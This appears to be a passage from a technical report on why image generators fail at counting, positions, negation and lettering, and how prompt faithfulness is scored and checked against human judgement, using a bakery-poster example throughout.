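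An image generator can fail at counting even when its instructions are clear. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models to draw one to ten spheres, using a distinct code for each number instead of words. With 10,000 or 50,000 training pictures, the models counted badly, although similar models got colours and positions right more than 90% of the time. Counting recovered with 100,000 pictures.

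Counting accuracy rose and then fell during training, while the training loss kept improving. A plausible reason is that the loss measures how well the model estimates noise across the whole picture, and one extra sphere adds little to the error in that estimate. Confining the spheres to fixed regions of the picture made counting far more accurate, which fits Yue and Vance's success with grids.

Large groups also require objects to keep out of one another's way. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator places each object independently in one of 50 positions, and that two objects in the same position look like one. For n objects, the expected number visible is

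50 × (1 − (49/50)ⁿ)

For two objects this gives 1.98, for ten it gives 9.1 and for thirty only 22.7. *NumBench* (2026) also uses a model of such collisions to explain why the shortfall grows so quickly. It tested nine systems on requests for up to 100 objects, and none stayed precise at high counts. The poster needs only two pears, but a request for fifteen candles on a cake is already in the difficult range.

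### Wrong positions and the wrong actor

Huang and colleagues define "left of" for scoring. A detector draws a box around each object. The first object counts as left of the second if its centre is further left, the horizontal distance between the centres exceeds the vertical distance, and the boxes barely overlap. To meet this definition, a generator has to connect a word with an area of the canvas and put the right object there.

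In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small image generators on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In one version, each word had a random vector with no built-in meaning. That model positioned shapes in two steps. At the first denoising pass, one attention head matched the relation word to an area of the canvas and marked it. A few passes later, another head used the mark to draw the right shape there. When the team stopped the first head from using the relation word, accuracy on positions fell from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads had almost no effect.

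The same experiment shows why word order matters. Without information about word order, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" are the same collection of words. When this information was missing, the share of pictures with colours on the right shapes fell from about 86% to 42%, and the share with the right positions fell from 84% to 21%.

A version that used T5 learned instead to take the position mainly from the vector for the second shape, which already contained information T5 had mixed in from the rest of the sentence. Hiding the word "above" made little difference, but adding "the" before the second shape cut accuracy on positions from 81% to 50%. The version with random vectors stayed at about 85%.

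Kaplan and colleagues' green dog experiment, in which T5 rarely transferred information between words, tested what an existing generator draws from one word. Wang and colleagues instead trained a generator specifically to use what T5 supplies, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. T5's vectors may contain relations that many generators don't use. The collapse caused by "the" comes from a model trained on a narrow set of sentences, so it may not occur in a commercial generator.

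A generator that doesn't use word order can also reverse an action. "A customer hands the baker a loaf" and "the baker hands a customer a loaf" contain nearly the same words, so such a generator will probably draw the more familiar scene, in which the baker hands over the bread. In *TIIF-Bench*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that CLIP often fails to distinguish "a boy is on the bottom of a bee" from its reverse.

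Good measurements are harder to find for actions than for positions. T2I-CompBench includes 1,000 prompts with actions and other non-spatial relationships, but it scores the resulting images with CLIPScore. CLIPScore relies on CLIP, so a picture could get a high score even if it shows the wrong person doing the action.

### Flowers in the empty vase

If the prompt says "a blue vase with no flowers", the softmax still gives the token "flowers" a positive weight. A location above the vase can draw on "flowers" more or less strongly, but it can't subtract it. To leave the flowers out, the encoder has to change the vector for "flowers" to represent their absence, or the generator has to learn to combine it with "no". T5 seldom transfers information between nouns and adjectives, and "no" may have just as little effect on "flowers". This is an inference, since Kaplan's team didn't test words such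 as "no".

Training data probably adds to the problem, because captions usually describe what a picture contains rather than what it lacks, and many photographed vases hold flowers. "An empty blue vase" is therefore a safer prompt, since it names a visible property and doesn't mention flowers.

Some diffusion generators also accept a negative prompt, a separate list of things to avoid. At each pass, the generator estimates the noise once with the prompt c and once with the negative prompt n, then combines the two estimates:

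ε̂ = ε(n) + w · (ε(c) − ε(n))

When w is greater than 1, the result moves away from what the negative prompt describes. This can remove flowers directly, but only if the user or the prompt rewriter takes "flowers" out of the main prompt and puts it in the negative one.

### Misspelt lettering

Text encoders usually receive pieces of words, not letters. The vector for "Flour" may represent baking quite well without specifying the word's spelling. The generator then has to learn from training pictures how each piece looks when written. *TextPixs* also attributes lettering errors to attention. When a generator has a token for each character, each token should dominate its own small area of the picture, and overlap between these areas leads to errors.

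A model can follow other instructions well and still be unable to write. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) contains 200 English prompts that ask for lettering, and *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports these scores on the test, out of 1:

| Generator | General match to the prompt | Lettering |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0.553 | 0.001 |
| Show-o2 | 0.798 | 0.002 |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | 0.819 | 0.106 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.851 | 0.857 |
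| Qwen-Image | 0.882 | 0.891 |

Show-o2 and Janus-Pro, both from 2025, each use a single network to interpret and generate pictures, so the ability to process language isn't enough to produce accurate lettering. Accurate lettering probably depends more on training with many pictures whose captions give the exact words shown. GPT Image 1 and Qwen-Image, also from 2025, already had far fewer problems with short English text than their predecessors.

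### The usual scene instead of the unusual one

Sometimes the encoder adds a meaning that the prompt rules out. Given "bats fly around a baseball stadium", a generator may draw baseball bats. Given "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", one drew a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues generated images from the vectors for individual words and found that the mistaken meaning was already in the encoding. For example, the vector for "pool" in "a pool by a table" produced a pool table on its own. To correct such errors, they encoded the affected phrase without the misleading context and put the new vectors back into the encoded prompt.

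Habit and poor binding can be hard to tell apart. Stable Diffusion turned "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo" into a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo. It may have swapped the colours, or it may have drawn both as they usually look. But the models that Rassin and colleagues tested also put pink on the chair in "a pink clock and a brown chair", and chairs aren't usually pink, so colours can end up on the wrong object even when habit doesn't explain the mistake.

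Unusual requests are common because there are so many possible combinations. With 1,000 kinds of object in ten colours, there are 10,000 coloured objects and about 50 million pairs. Four possible positions for each pair give about 200 million arrangements, even before varying the number of objects or adding lettering. No training set covers them evenly, so the generator has to recombine things it has learned separately.

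Jeong and colleagues tested this by withholding combinations from training. A model might be trained on many pictures of red spheres and many of spheres in a certain position, but none of a red sphere in that position. The more combinations they withheld, the worse the models did on the missing ones. Larger training sets helped but didn't remove the problem. Colours were the easiest to recombine and positions the hardest. Wrong colours were usually similar to the right ones, such as red for purple, and wrong counts were usually off by one, but wrong positions followed no clear pattern. When two kinds of object had never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one of them.

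### What newer designs fix

CLIP's 77-token limit can cut off a long rewritten prompt. CLIP has learned vectors for only 77 positions, two of which hold markers for the start and end of the text. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev also use T5, which accepts longer text, so words cut from CLIP's input can still affect the picture.

Even when a prompt fits within the limit, each token's vector in CLIP can depend only on that token and earlier ones, as *TIE* (2026) explains. In "brown pears", the vector for "pears" can include "brown", but not the reverse. T5's vectors can also depend on later tokens. However, Gemma has the same restriction as CLIP, so this can't be the main reason for CLIP's weakness.

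Even with T5, prompt length can affect the result. Wei and colleagues wrote a short and a long version of each test prompt. For example, they added dawn light, feathers and rippling water to a short prompt for more birds than fish. Stable Diffusion 3.5 handled the two versions differently, but GPT-Image-1 followed both consistently. Models with higher scores were generally less sensitive to length.

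Image generators also miss details because some of the captions they are trained on are too vague. If the caption of a picture with two pears to the left of a vase says only "still life with fruit", the generator can't learn from it what "two" or "left" means. Developers have therefore used AI models to write longer captions that mention more objects, colours and positions, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3 in 2023. But Zhao and colleagues point out that even strong vision-language models miscount objects in cluttered pictures, and a generator trained on captions with wrong counts will learn the wrong numbers.

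The rarity of some numbers in captions also explains only part of the bad counting. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web pictures, some numbers are much rarer than others, and Stable Diffusion 3 is worse at the rare ones. But when Jeong and colleagues made some numbers rare on purpose, rarity mattered less than the number of objects in the scene and the size of the training set. Rarity may matter more for numbers above ten, which their experiment didn't cover.

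Reasoning before drawing should help most when words can settle the difficulty. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, they did so for the hidden calculations but not for the spatial prompts. A planning model can also replace "no flowers" with "empty vase". Yue and Vance's grid suggests that a plan would help more with large counts if the generator received it as a layout rather than a sentence. When they described the grid in words, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still drew the right number in less than 7% of pictures.

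Recent image generators still often fail to satisfy every part of a prompt at once. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) estimate in *EPIC* that FLUX.2-Klein-9B satisfies 79% of the individual constraints in the GenEval 2 benchmark but only 34% of the complete prompts.

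## How faithfulness is scored and whether the scores match human judgement

Estimates like these depend on how someone decides whether an image matches its prompt. People can do this, but a test of several generators soon needs tens of thousands of answers. Most researchers therefore use software, often a judge model that scores an image by answering questions about it. Because the software makes mistakes, researchers check its scores against human judgements. The tests described here use written prompts and captions, not speech.

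### Comparing two encodings

CLIPScore uses both halves of CLIP. One turns the picture into a vector v, and the other turns the prompt into a vector t. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

CLIPScore = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Papers often multiply the result by 100, so VoxStudio's 28.71 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.29.

The calculation takes little compute, but it produces one number for the whole picture. If the poster scores 0.29, we can't tell from the score whether the vase has the wrong colour or the title is misspelt. There is no fixed pass mark either. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) points out that 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

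CLIPScore also has trouble with word order, because CLIP does. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, tested it on Winoground, a set of paired pictures whose captions mention the same things in different arrangements. Passing an item requires matching both pictures with the right captions and both captions with the right pictures. People passed 85.5% of the items and CLIPScore passed 7.8%, while random scores would pass 16.7%. CLIPScore could therefore rate a poster with blue pears and a brown vase as highly as the one the bakery owner asked for.

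### Detecting the objects

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks the parts of a prompt separately. It uses 553 short prompts built from templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]". An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, then draws a box around each object it recognises in the generated image and labels it with one of 80 names.

To check a count, the program counts the boxes with a confidence of at least 0.9, because a lower limit produced too many false objects. It checks positions much as T2I-CompBench does, by comparing the centres of the boxes. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose among the colour names. The picture passes only if everything is right, so GenEval is strict, although its prompts contain few constraints.

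GenEval couldn't score the poster because its 80 object names include "vase" but not "pear", and it has no check for lettering or for an empty vase. It also makes mistakes on objects it does cover. The background can show through a hole in an object and change the measured colour, overlapping objects can merge into one bounding box, and clip art can cause errors because it looks unlike the photographs used in training. Kamath and colleagues note that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the two boxes overlap too much.

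GenEval matched human judgement fairly well in 2023. Ghosh's team collected five human judgements on each of 1,200 images, and GenEval's verdicts matched them 83% of the time. People agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore reached 80% on all the images and 87% on the unanimous ones, even though the team chose the pass mark that favoured it most for each type of prompt.

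### Asking questions about the picture

Questions can cover much more than a list of 80 objects. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had the language model GPT-3 pick out the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. For the number of pears, these might be "Are there two pears?" and "How many pears are there?" A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the system discards any question on which the two models disagree. A judge model then answers the remaining questions from the picture. With N questions, expected answers a_i and the judge's answers â_i, the score is the share that match:

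TIFA = (1/N) · Σ 1[â_i = a_i]

TIFA scores agreed more closely than CLIPScore with human ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts. Spearman's correlation with the human ratings, which measures how closely two rankings agree and has a maximum of 1, was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore.

But a language model doesn't always divide a prompt evenly into questions. When Cho and colleagues checked TIFA's questions for 30 prompts by hand, only 65.4% were unique and 78.5% asked about a single fact. If three questions ask whether there are pears and one asks about the vase, the pears count three times as much. The judge model's answers can also contradict one another, for example that a picture contains no motorcycle and that the motorcycle is blue.

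Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) is meant to fix both problems. A language model breaks the prompt into the smallest facts that a picture can confirm, such as "there is a vase" and "the vase is blue". It turns each fact into one yes-or-no question and records which questions depend on others. If the answer to "Is there a vase?" is no, the system skips "Is the vase blue?" and gives no credit for it. On the same 30 prompts, 97.5% of DSG's questions were unique and 96.5% covered a single fact.

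The poster needs ten questions. They cover the eight constraints listed earlier, with "exactly two pears" split into the presence of pears and their number, plus a question about whether the picture is a poster at all. Suppose the generator gets everything right except that it leaves out the vase:

| Question | Flat checklist | Dependent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a poster? | 1 | 1 |
| Are there pears? | 1 | 1 |
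| Are there exactly two? | 1 | 1 |
| Are they brown? | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a vase? | 0 | 0 |
| Is the vase blue? | 0 | 0 |
| Are the pears to the left of the vase? | 0 | 0 |
| Is the vase free of flowers? | 1 | 0 |
| Does the title read exactly "Flour and Salt"? | 1 | 1 |
| Is the title at the top? | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7/10 | 6/10 |

The flat checklist may give credit for the absence of flowers even though the picture has no vase, while DSG withholds that point. The strict score is 0 either way.

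Another problem is that equal weights make a serious error count no more than a minor one. If the picture has a perfect vase but the title reads "Flower and Salt", it scores 9/10 on both checklists. The bakery owner might accept a poster without a vase, but she can't hang one that misspells the name of her shop. The misspelt poster fails only on the strict score, where a poster with slightly too green pears would fail too.

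### One question or many

Lin and colleagues argue that breaking up a prompt can destroy its meaning. Given "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG produced questions such as "is the someone talking angrily?" Their own measure, VQAScore, puts the entire prompt into one question and takes the probability that the judge model assigns to "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

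On Winoground, with the same judge model, VQAScore passed 46.0% of items, TIFA 16.0% and DSG 9.8%. Using the probability of a "yes" instead of a plain yes or no also preserves the judge's uncertainty. This matters because some judges answer "yes" too often. LLaVA-1.5, for example, answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground whose correct answer was "no".

Like CLIPScore, VQAScore doesn't show which part of the picture is wrong. With a long prompt, one misspelt word in the picture may hardly change the probability of "Yes".

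Soft-TIFA combines the two approaches. Kamath and colleagues designed it for GenEval 2, whose prompts also come from templates, so they could write one question per constraint without a language model and be sure of missing nothing. For each question, the judge model gives the probability p_i of the expected answer. The team averages these in two ways:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

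The arithmetic mean estimates the share of constraints that the picture satisfies. The geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the picture satisfies the whole prompt, because one low probability lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. Suppose the judge gives nine of the poster's questions a probability of 0.98 and the title question 0.10. The arithmetic mean is 0.89 and the geometric mean is 0.78, which is still a high score for a poster with a misspelt title.

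Soft-TIFA makes generators look better than they are at satisfying whole prompts. On GenEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had an average Soft-TIFA geometric mean of 44.6%, but its strict score from human judges was 31.0%. The geometric mean can rank generators, but it shouldn't be read as the share of usable pictures.

### How GenEval drifted away from human judgement

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published an audit of GenEval. They generated one picture per prompt with each of eight models, and another set from rewritten prompts with six of them. Three people checked each picture, for a total of 14 × 553 × 3 = 23,226 annotations. These are the scores for the original prompts, with the generators in rough order of release:

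| Generator | GenEval's program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The scoring program rejected about a quarter of Gemini's pictures, and people would have accepted at least seven in ten of those. It also scored Bagel 3.4 percentage points above Gemini, while people put Gemini 5.4 points ahead. Papers that introduce new generators often claim progress based on gains of only 2 or 3 points.

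Benchmark drift is the growing gap between a fixed automatic test and human judgement as image generators change. Kamath and colleagues attribute GenEval's drift to the growing difference between generated images and the COCO photographs its detector was trained on. Newer generators train on more data and on synthetic pictures, so their images look less like those photographs. In one case, the detector labelled a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird. The team suspects this happened because toothbrushes in COCO tend to appear in bathrooms and hands, and birds in the sky.

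Some of the gap would have opened even if the program had stayed exactly as accurate as before. Suppose it misjudges a share e of the correct pictures and the same share of the incorrect ones. If people accept a share h of a generator's pictures, the program will report

h · (1 − e) + (1 − h) · e

The 83% agreement in 2023 suggests that the error rate e was about 17%. The formula then predicts a score of about 45% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 78% for Gemini, close to the reported 44.8% and 75.4%. Wrongly accepted pictures roughly cancel out wrongly rejected ones for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but Gemini produces few bad pictures that could be wrongly accepted, so almost all of the errors lower its score.

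But 17% is probably too high, because some of the disagreement in 2023 arose where people also disagreed with one another. If e was 9%, the error rate on pictures where people were unanimous, the program should have given Gemini 85%. On these assumptions, the change in the pictures explains between 3 and 10 of the 17.7 missing points, and the rest comes from using an imperfect judge on a nearly perfect generator. Retraining the detector on newer pictures would recover only the points lost to the change in the pictures. Recovering the rest would require harder prompts or a much more accurate judge.

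Judge models can drift as well. Kamath and colleagues calculated VQAScore with three versions of the judge model Qwen, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version agreed well with people about generators older than itself and less well about newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people fell less, perhaps because a small question such as "Is the vase blue?" depends less on the overall look of the picture, but the team warns that it could still drift over a longer period. Replacing the judge regularly would help, but researchers would then have to rescore the old pictures to keep results comparable.

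### Which scores agree best with people

To compare scoring methods, Kamath and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen picture that people judged correct scores higher than a randomly chosen picture that they judged wrong, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_correct > s_wrong) + ½ · P(s_correct = s_wrong)

Random scores get 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. On GenEval 2, with Qwen3-VL as the judge, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean scored 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. Soft-TIFA therefore ranked the wrong picture higher in about one pair in 18, and TIFA in about one in 12.

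The choice of judge model matters about as much as the choice of method. With GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore reached 91.2% and Soft-TIFA 90.6%. With Qwen2-VL, the oldest of the three Qwen models, Soft-TIFA reached 93.0% and VQAScore 87.0%.

AUROC measures how well a method's scores rank pictures, not where to set the pass mark, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that we can use a score to judge whether a particular poster is right. AUROC can also compare pictures made from different prompts. Pictures for long prompts are wrong much more often than pictures for short ones, so a method can raise its AUROC simply by giving long prompts lower scores.

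Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, avoided this problem by comparing pictures made for the same prompt. Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, has 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 pictures arranged by number of errors. For "a boy in a green shirt poses with some fruit", one group of pictures might have no errors, another lack the fruit, and a third lack the fruit and show a blue shirt. A good score should fall with each added error. The benchmark doesn't rank missing fruit against a blue shirt, since people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

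The team introduced some errors deliberately by removing details from a prompt and generating pictures from the shorter version, then scored the pictures against the full prompt. Question-based methods did well on these pictures. DSG's best ordering score was 85.1 out of 100, compared with 75.0 for CLIPScore. The harder set contained errors that generators had made by themselves. On that set, CLIPScore got 69.3, while TIFA got 69.5 and DSG 73.0 with GPT-4V as the judge. With most other judge models, TIFA and DSG did worse than CLIPScore. CLIPScore was best at keeping the scores of neighbouring groups apart, with 90.3 against 76.6 for DSG, even though DSG with GPT-4V takes roughly a million times as much computation.

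These results seem to contradict the TIFA team's finding that TIFA agrees with people far better than CLIPScore does. The reason may be that TIFA's test mixed different prompts, which puts CLIPScore at a disadvantage because its scale shifts from one kind of picture to another. The shift matters less when every picture comes from the same prompt. CLIPScore may therefore be a reasonable way to pick the best of several posters, as long as the errors don't depend on word order, but a poor way to decide whether any of them is good enough.

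T2IScoreScore is also dated. Its pictures come from generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2, and its strongest judge was GPT-4V. The team didn't test VQAScore, and Soft-TIFA didn't exist yet. The finding that questions are no better than CLIPScore may therefore not hold with a current judge model.

Question-based methods do better in newer results, but these results come from the kind of test that Saxon and colleagues criticise. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods against human ratings of pictures made from many different prompts. On GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts collected from graphic designers, CLIPScore had a correlation of 0.168 with human ratings. With the small model Qwen3-VL-4B as judge, the correlation was 0.418 for Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean and 0.628 for VQAScore.

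VQAScore beat Soft-TIFA there, whereas Soft-TIFA had won on GenEval 2. With a larger judge model, VQAScore still led on GenAI-Bench, by 0.698 to 0.546, but Soft-TIFA was slightly ahead on the TIFA team's prompts, by 0.762 to 0.737. GenAI-Bench was a harder test for Soft-TIFA because a language model had to write the questions and many of the prompts involve comparisons or logic. The poster request has simple parts, so separate questions should suit it, but a request such as "the taller baker is holding the smaller loaf" might be better scored with a single question.

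Each new method has performed best in its inventors' own tests. TIFA outperformed CLIPScore, VQAScore outperformed TIFA, Soft-TIFA outperformed VQAScore, and DEPICT mostly outperformed the others. Saxon and colleagues warn that inventors may unwittingly pick examples that suit their method. The small differences between the leading methods are therefore less certain than the large gap between the program's scores and people's judgements in the GenEval audit.

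### When the right answer is "no"

Methods that always expect the answer "yes" can wrongly score prompts that ask for something to be absent. Suppose a language model turns "no flowers in the vase" into the question "Are there flowers in the vase?" If the vase is empty, a judge model might give "yes" a probability of 0.05, and DSG and Soft-TIFA would treat the correct image as a failure. If the vase is full of flowers, the probability might be 0.95, and the wrong image would get nearly full marks.

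Ramos and colleagues measured this problem on NegBench, where a method must choose which of four captions fits a photograph. Soft-TIFA's scoring rule was right 19.1% of the time, DSG 34.7% and VQAScore 84.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. VQAScore avoids the problem because its one question contains the word "no".

DEPICT has the judge model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone, and gives credit when the answers agree:

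agreement = P_picture(yes) · P_prompt(yes) + P_picture(no) · P_prompt(no)

If the prompt alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, the empty vase scores 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, and the vase full of flowers scores about 0.07. This rule was right 88.3% of the time on NegBench. The complete method, which averages this score with VQAScore, was right 86.9% of the time. But the same model gives both answers, so they can agree just because the same assumption affects both.

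Rewording the question as "Is the vase free of flowers?" also works, as in the ten-question example, but someone has to notice that the question needs rewording. GenEval 2 results can't show this problem because the benchmark's prompts contain no exclusions. The prompts also don't ask for lettering.

### How often judge models are wrong

All the question-based methods depend on the judge's answers. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of pictures that combine several reference images, compared judge models with the majority vote of five people on 5,924 checklist questions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each matched the majority vote about 85% of the time.

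That may be good enough for an average over thousands of questions, where some errors cancel out, but a strict score is much more sensitive to errors. If a judge had an 85% chance of answering each of the poster's ten questions correctly, and its errors were independent, it would pass a flawless poster only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). The real figure is probably higher, because questions such as "Are there pears?" are easy and errors tend to cluster in confusing pictures.

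Automated judges match human ratings better on some questions than on others. In the GenEval 2 study, Soft-TIFA gave four leading generators an average of 31.4% for actions such as chasing, while people gave them 65.0%. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that its judge agreed with people most about whether a picture was relevant to the prompt, but was too lenient about visual flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. Checking the lettering on a poster may therefore require a person or a program designed to read text.

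Judges seem better at spotting unwanted things. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 91% of 120 pictures about whether the generator had left out what it was told to avoid. So the trouble with "no flowers" seems to come more from the scoring rule than from judges failing to detect flowers.

How well scores match human judgement can depend heavily on the judge. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four candidate judges with expert labels on 2,400 outputs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best judge reached 0.81 and the worst 0.47. The worst had been trained specifically to act as a critic, so even a model built for judging should be checked against people.

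Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5's ratings of 168 pictures correlated with human ratings almost as strongly as human ratings correlated with one another (0.78 versus 0.80). But when people disagree about whether a picture matches a prompt, they may be interpreting the prompt differently, and only the person who wrote it can say what it meant.

### Testing what the speaker wanted

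These methods compare a picture with a text, so the score depends on which text the tester uses. A poster with a misspelt title can get full marks if it is scored against a faulty transcript. It can also lose points for leaving out a wooden table that the bakery owner never asked for, if the tester uses a rewritten prompt. Scoring against a corrected transcript solves both problems, but it still doesn't cover anything she wanted but didn't say.

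A test of spoken requests would have to start with people who want a picture, not with captions read aloud. Researchers could give participants a situation, such as advertising a bakery in its window, or ask them to request a picture they already need. The researchers should record these requests on ordinary phones, in kitchens and streets as well as quiet rooms, and include people with a range of accents and speech disabilities.

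Each participant would also state their intent separately. An interviewer could ask what the picture must show, what would be nice to have and what doesn't matter. The interview should come after the recording, because people who have just answered detailed questions will make more complete requests than usual. But it has to come before participants see the pictures, or they may adjust their account of what they wanted to fit an attractive result.

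The researchers could then give the same system four versions of each request: the recording, the recogniser's transcript, a corrected transcript and the full written intent. Suppose, with invented figures, that participants accept 45% of the pictures made from the recogniser's transcripts, 55% from corrected transcripts and 75% from the written intent. Speech recognition errors would account for 10 percentage points, and everything missing or unclear in the spoken words for another 20. Participants would still reject 25% of the pictures made from the full written intent. If they accepted more pictures made directly from the recordings than from corrected transcripts, that would be evidence that tone or timing had helped.

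The speaker should judge each picture without knowing which version or system produced it, mainly by whether they would use it for its purpose. A second person should check the picture against the written intent, since some speakers will accept anything attractive and others will reject a good picture because they have changed their mind. Judge models could score the same pictures to show how well their scores predict the speaker's satisfaction.

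With five runs of each recording, the researchers could report how often the first picture was acceptable, how often at least one was, and how often all five were. They would also need live sessions in which the speaker can answer questions and ask for changes, because a recording can't respond to "Do you want a photograph or a drawing?" In those sessions, they should count how many attempts people need to get an acceptable picture and how many people give up.

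The test wouldn't have to be enormous. To estimate a success rate of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

requests from different people. Five runs of one request don't count as five requests, because they share the same words and the same voice. Comparing accents would require a similar number for each group.

Several existing studies include parts of this design. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) covers figurative prompts, for which a picture can show what the words describe and still miss the meaning. Its scoring method agreed closely with 12 people who rated 30 pictures, but the pictures were not made from those people's own requests. *AtelierEval* (2026) uses 360 tasks to test how well people and language models write prompts. It therefore covers errors that arise before the generator receives the prompt, but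 its prompts, too, are written rather than spoken.

The experiment by Jahani and colleagues comes closest to testing whether images follow intent. People typed prompts to reproduce a target picture, so each person had a goal that was separate from their words. Researchers could repeat it with people describing the target aloud, although most people who ask for a poster have a vaguer goal.

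## How often current systems satisfy the whole request

No one has yet run such a test with spoken requests, so the best evidence comes from typed prompts. Three recent benchmarks check each picture against its prompt, one constraint at a time. GenEval 2 uses short prompts built from templates, Arena-T2I Hard uses long requests from real users, and GenOlympiad uses prompts chosen because image generators fail on them.

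### Short prompts with three to ten constraints

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2's 800 prompts from 40 objects, 18 properties (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations, and the numbers two to seven. Templates combine these mostly at random, producing prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Every object, property, number and relation counts as one constraint, so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The benchmark has 100 prompts for each number of constraints from three to ten.

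People checked pictures for half of the prompts. Qwen-Image did best when it received rewritten prompts, satisfying 85.3% of the constraints but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, satisfied 84.4% and 32.3%. The share of constraints that each generator satisfied depends heavily on the skill:

| Skill | FLUX.1-dev | Bagel | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
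|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 88.4% | 92.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Colours, materials and patterns | 68.3% | 75.9% | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Actions | 44.4% | 57.8% | 71.1% | 86.7% |
| Numbers | 55.6% | 55.6% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Positions | 37.0% | 50.6% | 60.2% | 70.2% |

The two best generators almost never leave out an object, but they get the number of objects wrong about three times in ten. The figures for actions are the least certain, because they seem to come from only about 45 cases per generator. Many of the errors with colours and materials are binding errors, in which the generator gives a colour or material to the wrong object.

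These rates give a rough estimate for part of the poster. "Two brown pears to the left of a blue vase" has two objects, two colours, a number and a position. If Gemini's errors were independent, it would get all six right in

0.990² × 0.914² × 0.701 × 0.702 ≈ 0.40

or 40% of attempts. People accepted 36% of its pictures for prompts with six constraints. The poster should do better than that, because two is the easiest number in the benchmark and pears beside a vase are a far more familiar sight than a metal flamingo. But it also needs an empty vase and correct lettering, which GenEval 2 doesn't test.

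### Why satisfying most constraints isn't enough

If a generator satisfies each constraint with probability p, and the errors are independent, it satisfies all n constraints with probability pⁿ. GenEval 2 has equal numbers of prompts at each length from three to ten, so the expected strict score is

(p³ + p⁴ + … + p¹⁰) / 8

If a generator meets each constraint independently with probability 0.853, it should meet all of them in about 38% of prompts, ranging from 62% for prompts with three constraints to 20% for those with ten. Qwen-Image's actual rate was close to this, at 35.8%, measured on the same pictures as its 85.3% rate for individual constraints. A generator can therefore get about 85% of the details right and still fail almost two-thirds of the prompts.

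The same calculation fits other generators less well. These results are for the original prompts, except in the last row:

| Generator | Constraints satisfied | Whole prompts, if errors were independent | Whole prompts, as people judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 11% | 15.3% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 15% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 30% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 36% | 31.0% |
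| Qwen-Image, rewritten prompts | 85.3% | 38% | 35.8% |

Each strict score is based on about 400 pictures, so it has a margin of error of up to five percentage points. Some of the differences could be due to chance, but there are also good reasons to expect the formula to overestimate some scores and underestimate others.

Errors can cluster in the same images, which raises the share of images that satisfy the whole request. For example, a generator that leaves out a vase also fails on the vase's colour and position, so three errors affect one image when they could have affected three. If a generator satisfies each of two constraints 85% of the time, it satisfies both 72% of the time when the errors are independent and 85% of the time when they always occur together.

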